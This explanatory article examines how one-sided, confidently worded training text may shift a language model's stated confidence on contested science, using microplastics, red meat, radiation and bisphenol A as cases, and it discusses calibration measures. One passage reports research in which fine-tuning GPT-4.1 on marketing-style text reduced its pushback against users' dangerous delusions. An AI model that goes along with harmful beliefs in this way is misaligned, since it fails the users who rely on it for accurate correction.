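# How advocacy-toned training text changes a language model's confidence on contested science

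## How a language model learns from text, and how its confidence is measured

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their makers have trained further to answer questions. Language models learn from text people have written, and much of what people write about open scientific questions argues for one side. Advocacy-toned text does this by selecting evidence, wording it confidently, or both, though each of its claims is at least partly warranted. A contested question is a scientific question on which informed experts still disagree or rate the evidence as weak. We need to understand how training works and define "sure" carefully to tell whether training on advocacy-toned text changes how sure an assistant sounds about contested questions.

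The health effects of microplastics, plastic particles smaller than five millimetres, are contested. The two invented passages below describe the same finding about them. The first is neutral.

> In a 2024 study, surgeons removed fatty plaque from the neck arteries of 257 patients, and researchers tested it for plastic particles. Over about 34 months, 30 of the 150 patients with detectable plastics had a heart attack, had a stroke or died, compared with 8 of the 107 without. The association held after adjustment for age, diabetes and other risk factors (hazard ratio 4.53, 95% confidence interval 2.00 to 10.27). The study was observational, so it does not show that plastics caused the events. The team could not rule out laboratory contamination.

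The second is in an advocate's voice.

> Plastic has turned up inside human arteries, and the results are alarming. Researchers examined plaque from the necks of 257 patients and found plastic in most of them. Those patients clearly faced a grimmer future, with more than four times the risk of heart attack, stroke or death. One in five suffered such an event within about three years.

The numbers are real and come from *Microplastics and Nanoplastics in Atheromas and Cardiovascular Events* (Marfella, Prattichizzo and colleagues, 2024), which followed patients after surgery. A hazard ratio compares how fast events accumulate in two groups. The advocate's passage differs from the neutral one partly in selection, the choice of which true findings to report and which to leave out. It omits the event count for the comparison group and the warnings about causation and contamination. It also differs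 in tone, meaning wording that signals certainty, alarm or promotion without changing the factual content, such as "alarming", "clearly" and "grimmer". A writer can use either without the other. Without its loaded words, the advocate's passage would be calm but still one-sided, and adding those words to the neutral passage would make it shrill without removing any caveats.

Even the neutral passage is somewhat selective. It gives only the adjusted hazard ratio, though the unadjusted one was 2.84 and a stricter writer would give both. An advocate for the other side could also cite the same paper, since Marfella and colleagues note that cardiovascular disease has become rarer over decades in which exposure to plastics presumably rose. A calm tone doesn't guarantee accuracy either. The review *Microplastics and Nanoplastics in the Human Diet* restates the 4.5-fold association and warns against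 reading it as causal, but it lists "cardiovascular death" as an outcome where the study counted death from any cause.

Experts disagree about this evidence. The plaque study relied mainly on a technique that vaporises a sample and identifies the resulting molecules by weight, and it detected two plastics, polyethylene and polyvinyl chloride. Gioino (2026), in *Scientists are pushing back on warnings that microplastics damage your health*, reports the environmental chemist Cassandra Rauert's objection that the technique is currently unsuitable for identifying those two plastics in human tissue, because molecules from fat can mimic their signal. Marfella's team cross-checked its results using electron microscopy for 10 patients and isotope analysis for 26, so the objection weakens the finding but does not refute it. Osaka (2026), in *After One Scientist Questions New Microplastics Findings,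 Others Fire Back*, reports that many scientists responded to the wider doubts by saying that particles certainly enter the body, but that the amount that builds up in organs remains uncertain.

Advocacy-toned text differs from misinformation. The National Academies' *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025) defines misinformation as claims, stated or implied, that are "inconsistent with the weight of accepted scientific evidence at the time". On a contested question the weight of evidence has not settled, so a slanted passage often has nothing firm to contradict. The report treats misleading information, which is not false in itself but produces false beliefs, as a related category, and it calls for evidence that people were actually misled. One of its examples is a newspaper headline reporting that vaccinated people made up a majority of COVID deaths. The headline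 was true because most of the people at highest risk had been vaccinated, but the implication that vaccines do not work would be misinformation. The advocate's passage about plaque is a milder case. It never states that plastic causes heart attacks, but many readers would conclude that it does, and a filter that checks claims one by one would let the passage into a training set.

### From text to assistant

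Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The developer splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model to reduce the average loss

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token that actually came next and $T$ is the number of tokens. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Suppose seven in ten articles continue the words "microplastics in the arteries" with "cause" and three in ten with "may". The best prediction is then 0.7 and 0.3, whether or not the authors of the seven had the evidence for their verb. Advocacy-toned text enters here through its share of the corpus.

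A language model learns to predict hedges, the words and phrases that mark a claim as uncertain, along with the rest of its training text. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) examined a popular pretraining dataset and found that, on question-and-answer websites, expressions of uncertainty were associated with answers and expressions of certainty with questions. When GPT-3 completed trivia answers that began "I'm certain it's", it was right 42% of the time on one dataset. Beginning with "I would need to double check but maybe it's" raised that to 56%. They suggest that models may be imitating habits of language rather than expressing real uncertainty. GPT-3 is an old model, but the proposed mechanism is general, and it is the reason to expect the tone of training text to affect a model's confidence.

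Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts, often questions paired with example answers. Developers call it instruction tuning when the examples teach the model to follow instructions. The set can be very small. For example, *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) used between 50 and 200 examples per dataset, including 50 pieces of supplement marketing in which every claim had research support. A company that fine-tunes an assistant on its own brochures may be adding advocacy-toned text without thinking of it as advocacy.

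Preference training rewards answers that human raters, or a model imitating them, prefer. Advocacy-toned text can be among the candidate answers, but the slant can also arise without it if raters prefer assured answers. Calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, often worsens in the training stages after pretraining. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that nearly all base models, which have had only pretraining, were well calibrated when they answered directly, and that later training could undo this.

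### Scoring confidence

A model is calibrated if, among all the claims it makes with confidence 0.7, about 70% are true, and likewise for every other level. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this. One sorts $N$ answers into bins by confidence and computes

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $\mathrm{acc}(b)$ is the fraction of them that are correct and $\mathrm{conf}(b)$ is their average confidence. The Brier score skips the bins and averages the squared gap between each confidence $p_i$ and its outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one:

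$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower is better for both the Brier score and the ECE. If seven of ten claims are true, a model that gives every claim a probability of 0.9 has a Brier score of $(7 \times 0.1^2 + 3 \times 0.9^2)/10 = 0.25$ and an ECE of 0.2. A model that gives every claim 0.7 has a Brier score of $(7 \times 0.3^2 + 3 \times 0.7^2)/10 = 0.21$ and an ECE of zero. For any constant answer $p$, the Brier score here is $0.21 + (p-0.7)^2$, so answering 0.9, which is 20 points too high, scores the same as answering 0.5, which takes no view either way.

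Constant answers of 0.7 are perfectly calibrated but not very useful, because they don't show which three claims are false. Suppose a model instead gives 0.9 to the seven true claims and 0.4 to the three false ones. Its ECE is 0.19, almost as bad as for constant answers of 0.9, but its Brier score is 0.055 and every true claim gets higher confidence than every false one. The ability to separate true from false in this way is called discrimination, and it is usually measured by AUROC. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, explain AUROC as how often a randomly drawn correct answer carries higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one. Random confidence gives 0.5. Training on confident prose might add 0.2 to every number a model gives, which would leave its discrimination intact, or it might compress all the numbers near the top of the scale.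 Compression is harder to repair, because rescaling can't recover differences that have disappeared.

All three measures need $y_i$, which nobody knows yet for a contested question. Studies have to use an expert grade or probability as a reference confidence instead, and choosing one is itself a problem.

### Four things that can shift

Suppose a developer fine-tunes an assistant on a thousand passages like the advocate's. At least four outcomes could change.

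1. The side taken. Asked whether plastics in plaque cause heart attacks, the assistant moves from "unclear" to "yes".
2. The stated probability. Asked for a number, it gives 0.8 where it used to give 0.5.
3. The density of hedges, for example how many times per hundred words it uses "may", "suggests" and the like.
4. The readiness to correct a user. Gioino mentions treatments that claim to clean plastics out of the blood, at up to £10,000. A user who is about to book one gives the assistant an opening to object, or to go along.

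These outcomes can change independently. An assistant might still answer "unclear" and give 0.5 after losing half its hedges, and one that gives a balanced answer to a neutral question might abandon it as soon as a worried user presses it. Graham and colleagues saw the fourth outcome change after a change in tone alone. When they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on accurate food-safety answers written in a wellness magazine's voice, its pushback against dangerous delusions fell from 0.74 to 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. Fine-tuning on the supplement marketing, which combined selection with tone, lowered it about as much, to 0.59. Delusions are not contested science, so the result does not apply directly, but it does mean that an experiment recording only the stated probability could miss a real effect.

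### Stated and internal confidence

Stated confidence is the certainty a model expresses, as a number or in words. The simplest way to measure it is to ask the model. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, had each model answer a question and rate its own answer from 0 to 10. Ordinary users rarely ask for a rating, so other researchers estimate confidence from the hedging in a model's answers. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, collected 10,000 hedged sentences from four models, paid people to score how confident each one sounded from 0 to 100, and trained a small model to predict the scores. Its typical error was about 7 points, compared with 13 or 14 for GPT-5 with a direct prompt. Only 64 of the roughly 1,600 sentences in their final test set came from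 the high-confidence level, the range that matters most for advocacy-toned text.

Internal confidence is the certainty that researchers estimate from a model's output probabilities, repeated samples or internal activations. For a multiple-choice question, they can take the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D, rescale them to sum to one, and use the value for the chosen answer. Free-form answers have no single token to inspect, so Zhang and colleagues drew five answers to the same question, grouped those with the same meaning, and computed the entropy of the groups, which is high when the answers differ widely in meaning. Sarfati and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's activations as input and estimate whether its forecast is correct. The probes had much lower calibration error than the probabilities the forecasting model stated. But they were trained on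 forecasts with known outcomes, which contested questions lack.

A model's stated confidence mostly doesn't match its internal confidence. Across eight classification tasks and 30 models, Zhang and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.135 between the two on individual questions. Averaging over whole tasks and prompts raised the correlation to 0.48, so a model can look consistent overall even when its figures mean little for individual questions. Instruction-tuned models' stated confidence was worse calibrated than that of base models, with an expected calibration error of 0.287 against 0.191. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) also found that instruction tuning worsened calibration, though it raised accuracy.

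A model's stated confidence can fail to track its internal confidence partly because its ratings are compressed. If it gives 9 or 10 to nearly everything, the ratings cannot reflect differences in internal confidence, however large. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites tests in which instruction-tuned models of three to nine billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. Probes on the same questions reached AUROC values of 0.6 to 0.8, so the activations contained information that the stated ratings did not reflect. The same paper cites work by Miao and Ungar, who found that the signals for calibration and stated confidence lie along unrelated directions in a model's activations. If that holds generally, training could change one without changing the other. Prompting already has a similar effect. In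 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, cues such as approval or criticism raised stated confidence without bringing it closer to internal confidence.

A given hedge may also not keep the same meaning across contexts. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, allowed that a model might use "perhaps" differently from people but consistently. For 13 models on 11 datasets, they used agreement between repeated answers to compute the average internal confidence behind each hedge, and checked how well that average predicted confidence elsewhere. For GPT-5, the prediction was off by 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and by 0.26 on other datasets. Much of the apparent stability in how models ranked their hedges came from the contrast between hedging and not hedging. With unhedged sentences removed, the rank correlation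 across datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. Counting hedges therefore measures how tentative an answer sounds, but gives only rough evidence of the model's internal confidence.

Researchers don't agree on which of these measures is best. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compares token probabilities, agreement between samples, stated percentages and hedges on the same 1,000 questions in each language. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier studies that reached conflicting conclusions about stated versus internal confidence, and shows that which one looks better can depend on how they are measured, even when the answers stay the same. In Tao and colleagues' results for GPT-5 mini, a small model from 2025, stated numbers were better calibrated than hedges on one set of factual questions (an ECE of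 0.29 against 0.48) but worse on another (0.32 against 0.25).

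## What confidence is right when the science is unsettled

On a contested question, an expert grade or probability has to serve as the reference confidence, in place of the missing outcome. If the evidence supports a probability $r$ for some claim and a model answers $p$, the model's expected Brier score is

$$\mathbb{E}\,(p-y)^2 = r(1-r) + (p-r)^2.$$

The first term doesn't depend on the model's answer, so the best answer is $r$. But a reference confidence is only as good as the judgement of the experts who supply it. If they settle on 0.5 where the evidence supports 0.7, the score will penalise a model that answers 0.7.

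### Four substitutes for the truth

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses separate scales for confidence and likelihood. Confidence runs from "very low" to "very high" and rises with the strength of the evidence and with agreement among scientists. Likelihood terms stand for probabilities, so "likely" means at least 66% and "virtually certain" means at least 99%. Under the panel's guidance, authors state a likelihood for an event only when their confidence is high or very high. A finding labelled "likely (high confidence)" therefore gives both a probability and a judgement of how well supported that probability is.

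In practice, scientists don't keep the likelihood and confidence scales fully separate. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed scientists writing for the panel. The scientists gave wider probability ranges for the same likelihood term when it came with "medium confidence" than with "high confidence". Their confidence rose more with stronger evidence than with greater agreement. When the evidence was robust but agreement was low, 14% declined to assign any confidence level, compared with 3% when both were high. In earlier interviews cited by Kause and colleagues, some IPCC authors treated the two scales as interchangeable.

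Medicine mostly uses GRADE, a system for rating the certainty of the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. "High" means the raters are very confident that the true effect lies close to the estimate. "Low" means the true effect may be substantially different. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies normally starts at low. Raters then lower the rating for risk of bias, inconsistent results, indirectness, imprecision or likely publication bias. They can raise it if the effect is large, if it grows with the dose, or if the remaining confounding would have hidden an effect rather than created one.

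Expert surveys can cover questions that no panel has graded, but the result depends on who is surveyed, as the microplastics dispute shows. Matthew Campen, a toxicologist who measures plastic in organs, argues in *How many microplastic particles are really in our bodies?* (Colino, 2026) that some of his critics are analytical chemists with little experience of complex biological specimens. Marja Lamoree, who led an early study of plastic in blood, makes nearly the opposite complaint in *Scary Findings on Microplastics in Our Bodies May Be Flawed*, a Guardian report reprinted by Mother Jones. She thinks most of the weaker papers come from medical and metabolomics groups without a background in analytical chemistry. A survey of one profession would give a different reference confidence from a survey of the other.

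The last substitute is to wait until the question is resolved. This gives a real outcome, but only for questions that are eventually resolved, often many years later. Waiting also makes it possible to test grading systems. In *The predictive validity of quality of evidence grades for the stability of effect estimates was low*, Gartlehner and colleagues (2016) checked whether estimates with better grades under a US variant of GRADE were more likely to hold up as evidence accumulated. The grades separated stable from unstable estimates poorly, so a grading system can have its own problems with calibration and discrimination.

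### Certainty of evidence is not probability

The grades can't be read as probabilities, with "high" as 0.9, "moderate" as 0.7, and so on down to 0.1 for "very low". Suppose the only studies of some food are few and weak. The evidence that it raises the risk of cancer then has very low certainty, and so does the evidence that it doesn't. If "very low" meant a probability of 0.1, the probabilities of the claim and its denial would add up to 0.2, when they have to add up to 1.

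A grade describes how firmly the present evidence settles the answer. The probability that a claim is true also depends on what was known beforehand from chemistry, animal studies or similar substances. A claim can therefore be probable even when the evidence is thin, and strong evidence can show that a claim is probably false. For the GRADE Working Group, Hultcrantz and colleagues (2017) define certainty as how sure raters are that the true effect lies on one side of a chosen threshold or within a chosen range. This brings a grade somewhat closer to a probability, but the grade then depends on the threshold. Raters may be fairly sure that an effect is above zero but quite unsure that it is large enough to matter.

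An assistant should use the grade mostly to decide how firmly to state an estimate and how readily to expect to revise it. If the grade is "low certainty", the assistant should hedge the estimate and explain why. A model makes an error if it reads "low certainty" as "probably false" or ignores the grade.

### Microplastics in human tissue

In *Bioaccumulation of microplastics in decedent human brains*, Nihart, Garcia and colleagues (2025) measured plastic in autopsy tissue by pyrolysis, the vaporising technique used in the artery study. Brain samples from 2024 had a median of 4,917 micrograms of plastic per gram, up from 3,345 in 2016. Liver and kidney samples from 2024 had little more than 400. Twelve brains from people with dementia had a median of 26,076. Dementia weakens the barrier between blood and brain and impairs clearance, which would itself let plastic build up, so the team did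 not infer that plastic causes the disease. Campen, the senior author, told news outlets that an average brain held about a plastic spoon's worth, and the comparison spread. IFLScience's *RFK Jr Says You Have A Spoonful Of Plastic In Your Brain* (2026) covers the US health secretary's use of it and quotes a complaint that the public "is being fed with sensational scraps of information".

The main criticism, from Cassandra Rauert, is that fat can be mistaken for plastic. Polyethylene, which made up about three quarters of the plastic reported in the brain, is a long chain of carbon atoms, and so is much of a fat molecule. Rauert, Charlton and colleagues (2025) explain in *Assessing the Efficacy of Pyrolysis–Gas Chromatography–Mass Spectrometry for Nanoplastic and Microplastic Analysis* that heat breaks both into the same series of smaller molecules. Their cleaning procedure for human blood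 reduced the false polyethylene signal but did not remove it, which is partly why they judged the method unsuitable.

In the brain study, the team dissolved tissue in a strong alkali before the measurement. About 3 milligrams of residue remained from 500 milligrams of liver or kidney, but about 41 remained from 500 milligrams of brain. At the 2024 median, that much brain tissue would hold about 2.5 milligrams of plastic, or 6% of the residue. The share for liver and kidney is about 7%, so most of the residue in all three organs was something other than the plastic they measured. Nihart and colleagues point out that the larger residue from brain is in proportion to its larger amount of plastic, which they take as consistent with their result. The same pattern would also appear if a roughly constant share of undigested tissue were being measured as plastic.

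In *Matters arising*, the accepted manuscript of a formal critique, Monikh, Materić and colleagues (2025) add that obesity could explain the rise in the readings over time. Obesity increases fat in the brain and liver but not in the kidneys, and the readings followed the same pattern, though the critics did not measure fat in the samples. Some of their other points are weaker. They calculate that a gram of brain would have to contain about $10^{15}$ particles and doubt that so many would fit, but the reported amount of plastic would fill only around half a percent of the tissue's volume. They also write that the study reported no procedural blanks, the plastic-free samples that reveal contamination, but Nihart and colleagues do describe tests of their alkali, storage fluid and tubes. The abstract of the published version, *Challenges in studying microplastics in human brain*, uses the milder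 phrase "limited contamination controls".

Campen, West and colleagues (2025) published a formal reply in the same journal. In the March 2026 slides *Micro- and Nanoplastics and Human Health*, Campen notes that polypropylene also increased over time, and that the molecule used to identify it has no known interference from tissue. Campen also reports that a harsher digestion of new dementia samples gave lower concentrations but consistent trends. Campen thus concedes part of the criticism about amounts while defending the pattern. There is also some doubt about the fat problem itself, because *NIST Polymer Pyrolysis Search*, which describes a tool for identifying plastics, reports "minimal success" in reproducing the false signal from fat and suggests that it may depend on instrument settings.

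In *Microplastics in the brain*, the German Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) accepts initial evidence of plastic in brains but considers the measured amounts implausibly high. It also thinks fat cannot explain the whole gap between the dementia samples and the others, because their fat content could not differ by that much. The institute knows of no reliable toxicological evidence that microplastics in food pose health risks.

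The artery study has met similar objections. Mother Jones reports that critics faulted it for not testing blank samples from the operating room. Colino found that experts disagreed about the study. The paediatrician Philip Landrigan considers it well designed, while Kevin Thomas, a co-author of the blood study, thinks it measured leftover fat. If Thomas is right, something other than plastic might explain the association with heart attacks and strokes.

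The claim that some plastic reaches human tissue is fairly well supported. *Microplastics in the Olfactory Bulb of the Human Brain* (Amato-Lourenço, Dantas et al., 2024) found particles in 8 of 15 people using infrared spectroscopy, which doesn't involve pyrolysis. Dušan Materić, who called the brain paper "a joke", also told the Guardian that it is safe to assume we have plastics in us. Researchers dispute the amounts and, to a lesser degree, the rise since 2016. The effect on health is unknown, and Campen himself rated the evidence on health outcomes "Not strong" in his slides. In November 2026, Russo reported further plastics in the brains of people with dementia in *Researchers may have to 'revise a lot' of theories about dementia*, but any link to neurological disease was still unknown. An assistant should therefore be confident that plastic is present, doubt that the brain holds a spoon's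 weight of it, and say that any figure it gives for dementia is little more than a guess.

### Two misleading accounts made of true sentences

An advocate who wants readers to worry could write this about the brain study.

> In 2025 scientists reported in a leading medical journal that the plastic they measured in human brains had risen by almost half in eight years. Readings from the brains of people with dementia were about five times higher than those from other recent samples. A second laboratory tested five of the older brains and got consistent results. Another team used a different technique and found plastic in the part of the brain that handles smell.

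An advocate who wants them to stop worrying could write this.

The technique behind the headlines about plastic in the brain is unsuitable for identifying polyethylene in biological samples, according to chemists who tested it on human blood. The brain is rich in fat, which can be mistaken for polyethylene. The brain study also contained duplicated images, and one of the scientists who formally challenged it called it "a joke". Germany's risk agency considers the reported amounts implausibly high and sees no reliable evidence that microplastics in food harm health.

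Every sentence in both passages is true. The first leaves out the problem with fat and the explanation that dementia lets plastic in. Its second laboratory used the same technique, so the agreement between the two does little to rule out an error caused by fat. The second passage leaves out the polypropylene, the infrared study and the harsher digestion. The Transmitter's *spoonful of plastics in your brain paper has duplicated images* also reports that the duplications probably do not alter the conclusions. A lack of reliable evidence of harm is not evidence of safety when few good studies exist. A reader could finish the first passage fairly sure that plastic contributes to dementia, and the second fairly sure that there is no plastic in the brain.

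Published writing on both sides goes a little further than this. *The human microplastic burden and brain health*, a perspective article, calls the plastic spoon "a measurement", though the figure comes from scaling up small samples by a disputed method. Gioino reports that scientists think obesity "might explain health problems better" than plastic does, but the critics had proposed that obesity might explain the plastic readings.

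Printing the two passages side by side would not fix either, because a reader might conclude that scientists are evenly divided over whether plastic gets into the body at all, which they are not. Presenting two sides as equally supported when the evidence favours one is called false balance. *Balance as Bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) found it in American newspapers' coverage of climate change, where just over half the sampled articles gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes of warming. A model can make the same mistake by answering "experts disagree" to every part of a question when they disagree about only one part. For the brain study, it should give separate levels of confidence for whether plastic is present, how much there is and whether it causes harm.

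### Red meat

In 2019 NutriRECS, an international group that applies GRADE to nutrition, advised adults to continue eating red and processed meat at their current levels (Johnston, Zeraatkar and colleagues, *Unprocessed Red Meat and Processed Meat Consumption*). Eleven of the 14 panel members supported the advice, which they labelled a weak recommendation based on low-certainty evidence. The reviews behind it found slightly less disease and death among people who ate three fewer servings a week, but the panel judged these differences very small and uncertain. The panel also gave weight to how much people like eating meat, and it did not consider the environment or animal welfare.

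Nutrition researchers, several of them at Harvard, objected strongly, arguing that GRADE suits drugs better than diets. Nobody can assign people to a diet for decades, so almost all evidence about long-term diet starts with a rating of "low". The largest trial in the reviews, with 48,835 women, had tested a low-fat diet and changed meat eating only modestly. Critics also pointed to industry ties, and the journal later issued a correction because Johnston had not disclosed a grant from an agricultural research agency in Texas. The methodological reply is that weak evidence stays weak even when better evidence is hard to get. That seems right about certainty, but it doesn't settle what to advise, because people have to eat something and a small probable benefit can be reason enough to change their diet.

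In this case, two respected scales also give opposite impressions of the same food. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer put processed meat in its top category, "carcinogenic to humans", alongside tobacco. The agency asks whether something can cause cancer at all, and it counts laboratory evidence on mechanisms. NutriRECS asked how much a realistic change in diet would alter a person's risk, and how certain that estimate was. One can consistently hold that processed meat causes some bowel cancer and that eating three fewer servings a week has a small, poorly measured benefit. A model whose reference confidence came from only one scale would look overconfident or underconfident on the other.

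Later studies have not settled the disagreement. Lescinsky and colleagues (2022) used the most conservative reading of the evidence and found only weak evidence linking unprocessed red meat to bowel cancer, diabetes and heart disease. Li and colleagues (2024) pooled data on almost two million adults and found a 10% higher rate of type 2 diabetes for each additional 100 grams of unprocessed red meat a day. Official guidance has also diverged. The Nordic countries' 2023 recommendations advise no more than 350 grams of red meat a week, while the US dietary guidelines of January 2026 include red meat among the protein foods they encourage. The associations are well supported, especially between processed meat and bowel cancer, but researchers dispute how much of them is causal, particularly for unprocessed meat. How much a given person would gain over a lifetime by eating less is largely unknown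 and depends partly on what replaces the meat.

### Low doses of radiation and bisphenol A

Regulators limit radiation using the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that the added risk of cancer is proportional to dose all the way down to zero:

$$\text{excess relative risk} = \beta D.$$

Here $D$ is the dose and $\beta$ is the slope. Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation*, followed 309,932 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States. They estimated a slope of 0.52 per gray for deaths from solid cancers, so a worker with a total dose of 20 milligray would have a death rate from these cancers about 1% higher than an unexposed worker. Restricting the data to doses under 100 milligray gave a steeper slope of 1.12 (90% confidence interval 0.45 to 1.80). For doses under 20 milligray, the interval included zero.

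The last result doesn't show that a threshold exists. Detecting very small effects takes enormous studies. Brenner, Doll and colleagues (2003) explain in *Cancer risks attributable to low doses of ionizing radiation* that if 500 people are enough to measure the effect of a given dose, a tenth of the dose would require 50,000 people and a hundredth would require five million. So for the lowest doses, waiting for the science to settle may never produce a reference confidence. Harm at high doses is beyond serious dispute, and harm somewhat below 100 milligray is fairly well supported. Scientists dispute whether risk stays proportional to dose below that, and at a few milligray the size of any effect is unknown.

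Expert bodies have long disagreed on this. In 2005 the French academies of science and medicine questioned the use of the linear model at low doses, and a year later the US National Academies endorsed the model. In 2021 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected petitions to abandon it. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to reconsider its reliance on the model and the related rule of keeping doses "as low as reasonably achievable", and to finish new regulations within 18 months. The order already described the models as lacking a sound scientific basis. In January 2026 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, told the Department of Energy to drop the "as low as reasonably achievable" rule from its own requirements. These decisions didn't change the evidence from the workers, but a language model that used official policy as its reference would have had reason to change its answer.

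Disagreement over bisphenol A, a chemical used in some plastics and can linings, is easier to trace to particular choices. In 2023 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) cut the daily intake it considers tolerable by a factor of 20,000, to 0.2 nanograms (billionths of a gram) per kilogram of body weight. It based this limit on an increase in certain immune cells in mice, from which it derived a human-equivalent dose of 8.2 nanograms per kilogram, and then divided by a safety factor of 50. The German institute BfR doubted that the change in immune cells was a reliable sign of harm. It used reduced sperm counts in rats instead and set a limit of 200 nanograms per kilogram, a thousand times higher than EFSA's. Most Europeans' exposure was between the two limits.

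Both agencies agree that high doses of bisphenol A harm laboratory animals. They disagree about whether the immune change matters and how to extrapolate from it. Nobody knows whether ordinary exposure has made people ill. A European Union ban on most uses of the chemical in materials that touch food took effect in 2025, with a transition period for industry. A tolerable intake is a cautious limit, so exceeding it does not necessarily harm a person. An assistant that cited EFSA's limit to tell a user "your exposure is making you ill" would overstate EFSA's conclusion.

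### When the experts are biased or slow

All of this relies on expert bodies, and expert bodies make mistakes. In March 2020 the World Health Organization announced that COVID-19 was not airborne, and it took more than a year to state plainly that the virus spreads through the air. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) argues that climate assessments have tended to understate coming changes because scientists value restraint. Governments choose some panels, and industries fund some panel members. A developer who trains an assistant to match such a body would copy its errors into the assistant and then count them as good calibration.

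A partial remedy is to collect dated judgements from several bodies with different funders and methods, and use their range as the reference instead of a single number. A model would then lose points only for answers outside the range. For bisphenol A the range would rightly be very wide, because two competent agencies differ a thousandfold, and a correct answer would include that fact. This works less well when all the bodies share an error, as they may have done over airborne transmission. A model should also be allowed to disagree with the experts when it can point to evidence they have not yet considered.

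The problem is smaller when measuring how advocacy-toned text changes a model's confidence. A researcher can train one copy of a model on neutral passages and another on slanted passages about the same findings, then compare their confidence. If the slanted passages contain no additional evidence, they don't justify higher confidence in the second copy. This comparison doesn't use a panel, so panel bias can't distort it. The researcher needs a reference confidence only to tell whether the shift moved the model closer to what the evidence supports.

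## What a reader can learn from true but one-sided reports

A one-sided passage can still contain evidence that a careful reader should learn from. How much the reader should learn depends on how the writer chose what to report. We can calculate this exactly for a small example with invented numbers.

Suppose a chemical is either harmful or harmless, and a reader starts by giving each possibility a probability of 0.5. A study of the chemical comes out positive, meaning that it links exposure to disease, with probability 0.6 if the chemical is harmful and 0.4 if it is harmless. Under Bayes' rule, a positive study multiplies the odds of harm by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and a negative one multiplies them by 0.4/0.6 = 2/3, so each negative cancels one positive. Researchers run ten independent studies and get six positives and four negatives. Starting from odds of 1, a reader who sees the full record reaches

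$$1.5^6 \times \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^4 = 1.5^2 = 2.25,$$

which is a probability of 2.25/3.25, or 0.69.

An advocate now reports only the six positive studies. A reader who takes them for the whole record gets odds of $1.5^6 = 11.4$ and a probability of 0.92. Every report was true and the arithmetic is correct, but the reader mistakenly treated "the advocate told me about six positive studies" as if it meant "there were six studies, all positive".

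Suppose instead the reader knows that researchers ran ten studies and that the advocate reports every positive one. The chance of hearing about exactly six is then the chance that six of the ten came out positive, and the likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{\binom{10}{6}\,0.6^6\,0.4^4}{\binom{10}{6}\,0.4^6\,0.6^4} = 2.25.$$

The reader's confidence is back at 0.69. The reader learned as much from the advocate leaving out the other four studies as they would have from a list of them.

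A reader can learn from true but one-sided reports only if they know the advocate's rule for choosing what to report. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) describes a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. Yudkowsky answers that the probability that the coin favors heads could now be almost anything. If the speaker had decided beforehand to report those three flips whatever they showed, the probability is 0.89. If the speaker reports every head, the other seven flips were tails and the probability is 0.06. If the speaker names three heads whenever there are at least three, it is 0.59. Much popular science writing probably resembles the last case, since an article has room for only a few studies and a large literature can nearly always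 supply them.

Selective reporting can make a false claim look almost certain if there is enough material to select from. *Deception by cherry picking*, a forum post, describes a coin that lands heads a third of the time. Someone tosses it 2,000 times but shows only 100 of the tosses, 70 of them heads. A reader who treated those 100 tosses as a random sample would calculate odds of $2^{40}$ to one, or about a trillion to one, that the coin is biased toward heads.

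### When nobody knows how many studies there were

Readers rarely know how many studies exist, let alone how many went unpublished. If the advocate reports all six positives out of $N$ studies, the odds of harm are $1.5^{12-N}$, so the same six reports favor harm when $N$ is below 12 and no harm when $N$ is above 12.

| Studies run | Probability of harm after six reported positives |
|---|---|
| 6 | 0.92 |
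| 10 | 0.69 |
| 12 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 0.23 |
| 20 | 0.04 |

A reader who thinks ten and twenty studies equally likely ends up at 0.52. This is higher than the average of 0.69 and 0.04 because six positives are more likely from ten studies than from twenty. The wider the range of plausible totals, the less the reader can learn from the number of positives. If every total is equally plausible, however large, the reader reaches the same answer from six reported positives as from sixty.

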